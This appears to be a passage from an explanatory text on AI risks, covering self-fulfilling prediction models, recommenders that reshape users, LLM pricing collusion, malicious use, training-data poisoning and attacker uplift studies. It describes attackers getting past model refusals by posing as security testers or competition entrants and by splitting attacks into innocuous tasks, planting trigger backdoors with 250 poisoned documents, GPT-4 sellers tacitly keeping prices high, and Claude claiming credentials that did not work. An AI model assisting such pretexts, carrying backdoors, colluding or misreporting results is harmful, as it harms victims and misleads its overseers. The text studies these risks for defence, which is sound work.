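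A hospital could try to catch these problems by checking whether a model's predictions remain accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses a hypothetical cancer clinic to show why this may not work. The clinic has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

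With two groups of 100 patients, the results might look like this:

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive after six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive after six months | 40 | 20 |
| Model's discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC, a standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The new policy causes 20 more deaths over six months, yet the AUC goes up. The patients who lost their treatment were those the model had already predicted would die, so their deaths make its predictions look better.

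A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If a clinic that treated nobody before starts giving an effective treatment to patients the model rates as high risk, the difference in outcomes between high-risk and low-risk patients shrinks, which lowers the AUC. A manager who watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also considered calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens. For example, the event should happen to 40% of the patients given a 40% risk. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for decisions, because using it has not changed anyone's outcome.

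Their mathematics covers a simple case with two groups of patients, one treatment, and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. They did not document this happening in a hospital. However, their numerical experiments produced harmful models even when treatment effects were not extreme, and doctors already use some scores to avoid treating patients with a poor outlook, for instance in small cell lung cancer. Evaluations should therefore examine the decisions that follow from a model. A randomised trial could compare the survival of patients whose doctors use the model with that of patients whose doctors do not, which an accuracy test cannot do.

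### Recommenders that change their users

A news site can get better at predicting what readers will click by learning more about them or by ending up with readers who are easier to predict. Suppose 50 readers always click on politics and another 50 choose between politics and sport at random. The best possible predictions are right 75% of the time. If the site shows so much politics that the second group leaves, accuracy rises to 100%, even though the site has learned nothing new about its readers.

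*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examined when a learning program will take this second route. A recommender might drive some users away, or it might change the interests of those who stay. Measured accuracy rises in both cases, and no one can tell why from that measure alone. Even a site that used a better proxy than clicks or engagement could have this problem, because the program can influence people's preferences.

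The experiments show that the training method matters as well as the objective. In one test, a program could take an action that lost it half a point now but gained it a full point in the next round. Its objective covered only the present round, so it should not have taken the action, and programs trained by ordinary methods almost never did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best. Programs trained this way often took the action. Copies that had taken it scored better later on, so selection favoured them, even though no copy was planning ahead.

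The same method had a similar effect in a simulated news service. It raised accuracy faster but also made users' interests change faster and further. The effect appeared only in programs that were right more than 60% of the time, perhaps because weaker ones could not exploit the changes in users' interests. Krueger's group tried to remove the incentive by moving programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

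The simulation cannot show that real recommenders change people's tastes, because Krueger and colleagues assumed that seeing an article on a topic always increases a user's interest in it. They based this assumption on psychological research in which people who had seen a false news story once were more likely to believe it later.

Evidence from real platforms is mixed and mostly short-term. The Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues found effects on readers' feelings but measured only immediate reactions. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months, and reported in *Science* in 2023 that polarisation did not change significantly. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of use, and the participants' friends still had ranked feeds. Still, the result counts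 against the claim that ranking algorithms quickly and strongly reshape political views. The danger that Krueger and colleagues describe, in which a platform's predictions improve because its users have changed, is plausible but unproven in practice, and neither experiment tested for it.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Programs can also change each other's data. Lum and Isaac give the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches and predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blame the overestimates on another Google program, which had begun to suggest flu-related searches to people who did not have flu.

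Pricing programs interact more directly, because each one learns from prices that the others have set. Economists worry that such programs could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. The market that researchers commonly use to study this has two sellers with similar products. With the standard settings, each item costs 1 to supply, and the profits per round are as follows:

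| Prices | Profit for each seller |
|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22 each |
| Both charge 1.92, as a single monopolist would | 34 each |
| One cuts its price to 1.66, the other stays at 1.92 | 41 for the first, 20 for the other |

At the competitive price, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. At 1.92, a seller can gain about 7 by undercutting its rival for one round. But if the rival then drops to the competitive price and the first seller has to follow, that seller earns about 11 less in each round of the price war than it would have if prices had stayed high. A seller that expects even one such round does better not to cut its price. High prices can therefore last without communication, provided each seller expects the other to retaliate.

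In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" that simple programs could learn this pattern by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each possible price and updates the estimate by trial and error. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not send each other messages, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices, and the punishment faded over several rounds.

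Critics had good reasons to doubt that this would happen in a real market. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, during which a real company would lose money on bad prices. A competitor could also exploit them easily once it understood how they worked.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied the period after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no record of which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. If the software had only helped managers to understand their customers, margins should also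 have risen at stations without competitors and at stations whose rival had not adopted it. The pattern therefore suggests that the software weakened competition, though the study does not show how.

### Language models as sellers

Part of the critics' objection does not apply to language models, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market that Calvano's group had used. Each of two sellers had its own copy. In every round, a copy received the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was a computer.

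Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. One version repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other said that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, where total profits came close to those of a monopolist. The models already had the information that lower prices bring more sales, so the difference came from what the instructions emphasised. A shopkeeper could easily write either instruction without thinking about competition law.

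Fish and colleagues searched the models' notes to find out why prices stayed high. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because a model's written reasoning may not explain its actions, the researchers also restarted the simulation about 3,000 times from early rounds, replacing a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. This shows that concern about price wars influences prices, but it is probably only part of the explanation, since so few sentences in the original notes mentioned them.

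In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models decided how much of several products to sell, and they cooperated by dividing the market among themselves.

There is still dispute about how far such results apply to real markets. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report similar findings with random noise, unequal demand, sellers that use different algorithms, and the newer model GPT-5.2. These results contradict the claim that collusion requires identical programs in a perfectly stable market. Companies have also begun to use generative AI for pricing. The paper lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among them, and cites research from 2026 in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That growth may have causes other than collusion, such as better knowledge of what customers will pay.

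Other parts of the objection remain. The main experiment had only two sellers, whereas an online shop may have dozens of competitors. No new company could enter the market to take advantage of the high prices, and no manager could overrule the model. Reflecting this uncertainty, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites both a paper on the "fragility" of collusion between AI agents and one that proposes certifying agents before they make market decisions. The laboratory work has shown that language models can keep prices high without being told to, but not how often they do so in shops.

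Such cases are hard for regulators because there may be no agreement to find. Competition law deals mainly with companies that coordinate, and here each company has only told a program to earn money. Neither version of the instructions in Fish's experiment mentioned collusion. But a company can no longer claim that the possibility was unheard of, and it can test its pricing program against a copy of itself before using it on customers. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, said in 2026 that a company cannot claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understands its pricing technology, and that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

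## Turning an adaptable system to a harmful purpose

A shop that lets a language model set its prices may overcharge customers by accident, while a fraudster can use the same model to write letters intended to cheat people out of their money. Neither has to build a new system, because the developer has already done the difficult work.

### What counts as malicious use

Malicious use is deliberate, but the harm need not be the user's final aim. A fraudster may care only about money, yet he can get it only by making the victim lose it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) defines the term loosely, to cover all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society".

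Intent separates malicious use from negligence. A nurse who copies a dose from a chatbot without checking it may kill a patient while trying to help. Much of what the EU AI Act calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is this kind of carelessness.

Whether a use is lawful is separate from whether it is malicious. A company may train a model to make its video app hard to put down, knowing that some teenagers will lose sleep. This is legal in most places, and the company accepts the lost sleep but does not aim to cause it. Some malicious acts are lawful too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that British law at the time prohibited sharing fake sexual images of real people but not making them, although the government planned to change this.

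Some attackers target an AI system's learning process instead of using the system as a tool. They corrupt the data or feedback that someone else's system learns from, as the fraudster does when he marks his own messages as legitimate. Brundage and colleagues counted such attacks as malicious use. This section treats them separately because different people are in a position to prevent them.

### Why a general method is easy to redirect

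A fixed rule that blocks the word *prize* has only one use, but a spam filter that learns can be retrained for others because it is a general method for finding which words go with a label. Suppose a fraudster obtains a copy and trains it on his old letters, labeling each one 1 if the victim replied and 0 if not. Without any change to the code, the formula that found the words typical of spam now finds the words that get replies.

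A user can redirect an adaptable system with new data, a new instruction or a new objective. A language model may need only an instruction in plain English. In a program that searches for good designs, the user can change what the search looks for. In each case, the user takes over a skill that would have been expensive to build.

Brundage and colleagues pointed to further properties that help attackers. A trained system often does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and its owner can run many copies. It can also distance attackers from their victims, which makes the attackers harder to trace and perhaps less reluctant to attack. New methods also spread quickly, since other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks.

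### The forecasts of 2018

Brundage and 25 co-authors wrote their report after a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and left out accidents, unemployment and arms races. They sorted the threats into three domains:

- Digital security, for instance automated hacking and personalised fraud.
- Physical security, for instance attacks with drones or hijacked vehicles.
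- Political security, for instance mass surveillance and fake recordings of politicians.

Within each domain they expected three changes. The first was that existing threats would expand because attacks would become cheaper. Suppose that researching a victim and writing a convincing personal message costs £50 in labour, and that one attempt in 20 succeeds. Each success then costs £1,000, so the attacker will ignore anyone from whom he can steal less. If software cuts the cost of a message to 50p, each success costs £10, and almost everyone becomes worth attacking.

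New threats would also appear. Some would involve tasks that people cannot do unaided, such as convincingly imitating a stranger's voice or steering every drone in a large swarm. Others would exploit weaknesses peculiar to AI systems, such as a self-driving car's tendency to misread a slightly altered stop sign. The typical attack would also become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace, and more often aimed at flaws in AI systems.

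Their scenarios have fared unevenly:

| Scenario in 2018 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hackers use AI in their attacks | Both criminals and state-backed groups do so |
| Fake recordings of political leaders | A crude video in 2022 showed Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender. In 2024 a cloned voice of President Biden urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary |
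| Automated surveillance to suppress dissent | Already under way in 2018, when Human Rights Watch described a police program in Xinjiang that flagged people for investigation |
| Personalised disinformation that sways voters | Campaigns use AI, but there is no good evidence that it has decided an election |
| Poisoned data that plants hidden behaviour in consumer products | Works in laboratory models, but researchers have not shown a complete attack on a commercial one |
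| Terrorists use a robot that recognises its victim, or an autonomous swarm | No well-documented case, although armies use drones with some automatic targeting |

The digital and political scenarios have come closer to reality than the physical ones. One likely reason is that software costs almost nothing to copy, while a physical attacker still needs a machine and usually explosives, which many governments control. Brundage and colleagues had warned that much of robotics was advancing more slowly than other parts of AI.

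Several of the changes also came late. In 2018 the group knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though 62% of people surveyed at a security conference expected one within 12 months. The report's five-year period ended in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT was released, and much of the malicious use now documented happened after that.

This record deserves only moderate credit as prediction. The group offered its scenarios as plausible illustrations and said some might prove impossible, so a scenario that didn't happen counts little against the group. Some of the general claims are also hard to check. For example, as the group acknowledged, nobody can tell from a fraudulent e-mail whether a person or a model wrote it.

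### A new instruction

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2025). The program posed as an image generator. While the victim used it, it requested commands from a language model and ran whatever the model returned. The commands collected information about the computer and copied the victim's documents, which the program then sent to the attackers. The researchers had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

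APT28 used an ordinary code-writing model and did not have to retrain it. An IT department might request the same commands to make a backup. The harm came from the program around the model, which ran the commands without the victim's knowledge and passed on the results.

Older malware carries its commands inside it, so defenders can recognise it by its code. A program that obtains fresh commands each time may be harder to recognise. The makers of PROMPTFLUX, another program in the Google report, tried to have Google's Gemini model rewrite the malware's own code to evade antivirus software. But they had switched off the part that would install the new code, and the program could not yet break into a device. Three of the five such programs that Google listed had appeared in real operations, and the other two were experimental.

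Attackers also misled models about their purpose. One group linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system the group had broken into, and Gemini refused. When the group claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, Gemini gave it useful answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that the same questions would have been harmless from a real competitor.

Attackers who depend on a hosted model are vulnerable, because the host can read their requests and close their accounts. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server, and these details helped Google disrupt the campaign. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers avoid this risk.

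Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware faster. This is a more modest claim than one about malware that rewrites itself, and measurements are needed to establish how much such help adds to what attackers could already do.

### New data

An image model trained on a vast collection of pictures learns how faces, bodies, clothes and light generally look. To make it depict a particular person, someone only has to fine-tune it on photographs of that person. Hawkins and colleagues found that as few as 20 photographs and an ordinary home computer could be enough. Most people who do this use low-rank fine-tuning, which produces a small add-on that others can download.

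The researchers counted such add-ons and other altered models on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 it held 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years. The tag was often misleading. For example, one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. In a separate sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers labelled 2,083 models of real people by hand, and 96% depicted women. They found no sign that any of these people had consented.

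The number of models used to make sexual images is less certain. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures and instead inferred the makers' intentions from tags and descriptions. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", but well under 1% carried "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages, so makers had a reason to leave out explicit tags, and the true share may be higher. Download figures do not show how much a model was used either, because one person may download a model and never use it, while another may make thousands of pictures with it.

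The supply did not depend on a few specialists or on large profits. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded such models, almost half had uploaded only one, although a single user had uploaded 975. Tips from other users totaled about $1,500. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better image model that anyone could download. The better general model also made its misuse more effective, even with the same photographs. By December, 44% of the new low-rank add-ons for Flux on Civitai depicted real people.

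Civitai's rules applied to the pictures on its pages and did not clearly forbid the models that produced them. A maker could advertise a model with innocent pictures, and people who downloaded it could then make pictures that the site would not allow. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the site banned models of real people. The ban makes such models harder to find, but it cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

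### A changed objective

Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on science and arms control, encourages its speakers to consider what harm their research could do. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) report in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that a speaker in 2021 described how his company had adapted its drug discovery software to look for nerve agents. Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the result in 2022 as "Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery".

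The software proposed molecules and scored them. When searching for medicines, it penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic. The team made it reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, the program generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules it predicted to be even more toxic. A program has to estimate toxicity to avoid poisons, and the same estimate can guide a search for them.

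Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules, so the predictions about them may be wrong. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but did not show that the molecules were dangerous.

In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the weapons-policy scholar Margaret Kosal explains that someone with a list of molecules would still have to make one, establish its properties, handle it safely and turn it into a weapon. This takes expertise and materials, and it is harder with a new, unstudied substance. Brackmann and colleagues, including Cédric Invernizzi, who had also worked on Urbina's paper, add that known chemical weapons would be an easier choice for an attacker. They still called the result a wake-up call. The Chemical Weapons Convention needs no amendment,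 because it prohibits any toxic chemical used as a weapon, including those not yet invented.

The three cases differ in how much the redirected system did by itself. The image models produce the harmful images directly. PROMPTSTEAL's model supplied one part of an attack that skilled hackers had planned, and Urbina's program supplied an idea that someone would still need a laboratory to pursue.

### Corrupting what someone else's system learns

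On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American and was supposed to improve through conversation. Within a day users had got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

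Microsoft already ran a chatbot similar to Tay in China, XiaoIce, which had about 40 million users and had caused no such trouble. Expecting the same on Twitter was the kind of error Merton described, in which people assume that what worked before will work again. How much Tay had learned is unclear, because some of its worst messages came from a feature that repeated what users typed. The damage was public, and Microsoft could see it within hours.

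Poisoned training data can cause hidden damage. Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker might plant documents there that teach a model to behave normally until its input contains a certain phrase, called a trigger. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. Ordinary tests will miss it because they do not contain the trigger. Developers can test for conditional misalignment with questions that resemble the training data, but only the attacker knows which phrase triggers a planted backdoor.

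Earlier researchers had assumed an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

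Poisoning the training text with 250 documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, as one earlier study assumed, the attacker would have needed to plant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

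The spam filter example suggests why clean data may offer so little protection. If a fraudster trains the filter to treat an invented word as a sign of a legitimate message, a million ordinary messages without that word will not change the word's weight. Clean text does have some effect in a language model, because the model's tasks share parameters. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of poisoned examples by clean data.

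The group found a similar result in fine-tuning, where they planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to plant it.

These experiments undermine the belief that size alone protects a model. As training sets grow, an attacker has more places to plant documents but does not need to plant more of them. However, the experiments do not show that anyone can sabotage a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. The backdoors were simple, and the largest model was small by the standards of leading developers. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives later safety training, and earlier evidence on this is inconclusive. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the filters that developers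 apply to web text.

### The same abilities in defenders' hands

A technology is "dual-use" when it can serve both good and harmful ends. Adaptable systems are dual-use almost by nature. A program that finds flaws in software helps developers fix them, but it also helps attackers exploit them. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that can design antibodies against influenza but might also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

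Defenders have used adaptability for longer than attackers. Spam filters and malware detectors learn from new attacks, and a large e-mail provider can use an attack on one customer to protect all the others. But attackers learn from defences too. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of a public service that checks files against more than 60 security tools. It helps people identify malware, but malware authors can also use it to find out which version escapes detection.

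Publishing research on attacks poses the same problem. Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their paper might encourage poisoning attempts. They published it because an attacker has to plant his documents first, while a developer who knows about the danger can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards. This argument supports publishing research on poisoning, but it would not justify publishing a list of toxic molecules, which few defenders could use.

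Restrictions on misuse also affect honest users. Suppose that 100 of every million requests for security advice come from attackers. A filter that stops 95% of them and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else will turn away 95 attackers and 9,999 honest users. Some of those honest users will be trying to protect their own systems, and some of the attackers will rephrase the request or switch to a downloaded model. The filter may still be worthwhile if one successful attack does enough damage.

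Restrictions burden legitimate users more when the harmful use closely resembles legitimate ones. Few people have a good reason to make a model that generates realistic images of a stranger without that person's permission, so a website that required proof of consent, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest, would inconvenience hardly anyone. By contrast, nearly everyone who requests code for copying documents has an innocent purpose, so it makes more sense to look for suspicious patterns across an account than to refuse individual requests.

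*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers restricting the chemical data used to train predictive models. But drug developers need toxicity data to keep medicines safe, and a model trained without examples of dangerous molecules cannot be used to identify them. Someone who wants a chemical weapon still has to make the substance, so controls on materials and laboratory work may be an alternative that hinders researchers less.

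Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication, or let customers use a system without handing over its code. They stressed that open publication lets scientists check and build on each other's work, and they did not want concern about misuse to become an excuse for commercial secrecy. They also doubted that limits on sharing code could stop determined, well-funded attackers, who can steal the code.

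They were more hopeful about stronger defences, though not for everyone. Large technology companies can protect hundreds of millions of customers, but people then depend more on those companies, and an attacker who breaks into one can do more damage. Small firms, poorer states and individuals would get good protection only if someone built it into ordinary products or offered it cheaply.

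## How much AI adds to what attackers can do

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. Safeguards that inconvenience honest users are easier to justify if AI gives attackers a lot of uplift.

### Use and uplift

Estimating uplift, or how much AI adds to what an attacker can do, requires a comparison with what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe in a real crime. A fraudster's chat history is evidence that he used a chatbot, but not of how he would have done without it. Similarly, a burglar who found a house by satellite navigation could probably have managed with a map.

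Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability *p*₀ without AI and *p*₁ with it. Researchers can express uplift as the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ or the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀, and the two measures may rank attackers differently. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 4% and an expert's from 60% to 66%, the novice has the larger ratio (4 against 1.1) but the expert has the larger difference (6 percentage points against 3). The total effect also depends on the number of attackers. If 1,000 novices and 20 experts each try once, AI adds 30 successful attacks by novices and about one by experts, although the experts may choose more damaging targets.

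A good test of how much AI helps attackers needs a comparison group that works without AI. Participants should preferably be assigned to groups at random, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not. The tasks should include the tedious parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and avoiding notice. Researchers also need to know how skilled the participants are, and they should test current models, since a result for one model may not hold for its successor. Few studies meet all these conditions, partly because researchers can hardly run randomized trials on real criminals.

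### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of AI in a cyberattack. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it considers Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

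The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to common hacking tools. Their own software split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate when seen separately, such as scanning a network or testing a password. They also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. A person chose the target, and Claude then explored the network, looked for a flaw and wrote code to exploit it. In one example, this took Claude one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

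That percentage describes how the group divided its work, not how much AI added to what it could do. A state-sponsored group could have hired more hackers, and this one relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, so AI probably helped mainly by saving labour. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was smaller, because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, and the operators had to check its results.

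Outside experts also objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces such as network addresses that let other companies look for the same attacker. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The company's estimate of 80% to 90% is about its own product and is based on data that outsiders cannot inspect, though these objections do not suggest that it invented the campaign.

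### A simulated company network

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are easier to interpret because the institute controls the conditions. It built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

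AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one network in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, these results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and about 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5, so the apparent doubling could be luck. A second network, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of improvement. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

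Both networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's, because the model started with access, no one was defending them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not tell how the model would do against strong defences.

No human attackers took part, so the tests do not directly measure how much AI helps attackers. They do indicate how much it could help someone who could not carry out any of the 32 steps alone. With such a model, that person would mainly need access to a poorly defended network and the ability to give instructions. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but this helps only until attackers can obtain an equally capable model.

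### What the misuse cases add

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the AI's contribution and the observed or potential damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

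Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. Most attackers used Claude for preparation, and 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (getting from one computer to others inside a network), but they had the highest average scores.

This is evidence that less skilled attackers are attempting more serious things. However, the score measures how worrying an account is, not whether an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The data also leave out attackers Anthropic missed and those who used other companies' models.

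In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described individual cases from the previous nine months. Among them were:

- A single French-speaking activist who attacked political parties, media and think tanks in Europe. He or she used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and broke into at least four sites. From a campaign platform the activist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions.
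- A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates. Its agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month.
- A Russian espionage operation whose agents checked whether antivirus products recognised its malware. If they did, the agents rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection.
- Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who took over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.

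The activist's case most strongly suggests that AI made an attacker more capable. Anthropic, which investigated it, estimates that such a campaign would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, but this depends on how capable the activist already was. AI mostly made the Russian group faster; that group probably had skilled staff and state support. Microsoft independently described the group's method of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi, which supports Anthropic's account of the intrusions but does not establish how much AI contributed.

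Press coverage adds little confirmation because the stories from WDBO and The Next Web (*Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*) relay Anthropic's own report.

The company also says these were its most notable cases, not typical ones, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. Apart from one case of illicit model copying, none involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This may be because safeguards deterred attackers or because Anthropic missed some misuse. Either way, the documented attacks show what people did with models weaker than the best available.

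### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology, unlike cybersecurity, has a large randomised trial in a realistic setting. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the procedures.

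The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from. The three central tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI doubled a novice's odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the researchers calculated that a trial of this size would detect the difference only 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would detect it 73% of the time. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

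After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore range from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%.

The AI group also made more partial progress and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and those with AI finished about six days earlier on average. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a novice may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn manual techniques by watching someone.

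#### Why the trial may already be out of date

The participants used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. A more accurate model could change the result considerably if wrong DNA sequences were the main obstacle, but better text would help less if the obstacle was manual skill. The trial cannot show which it was, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models had appeared by October 2026.

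The setting differed from a real attack in other ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make a real project harder. But they could use AI only during the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, so a more determined user might have benefited more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

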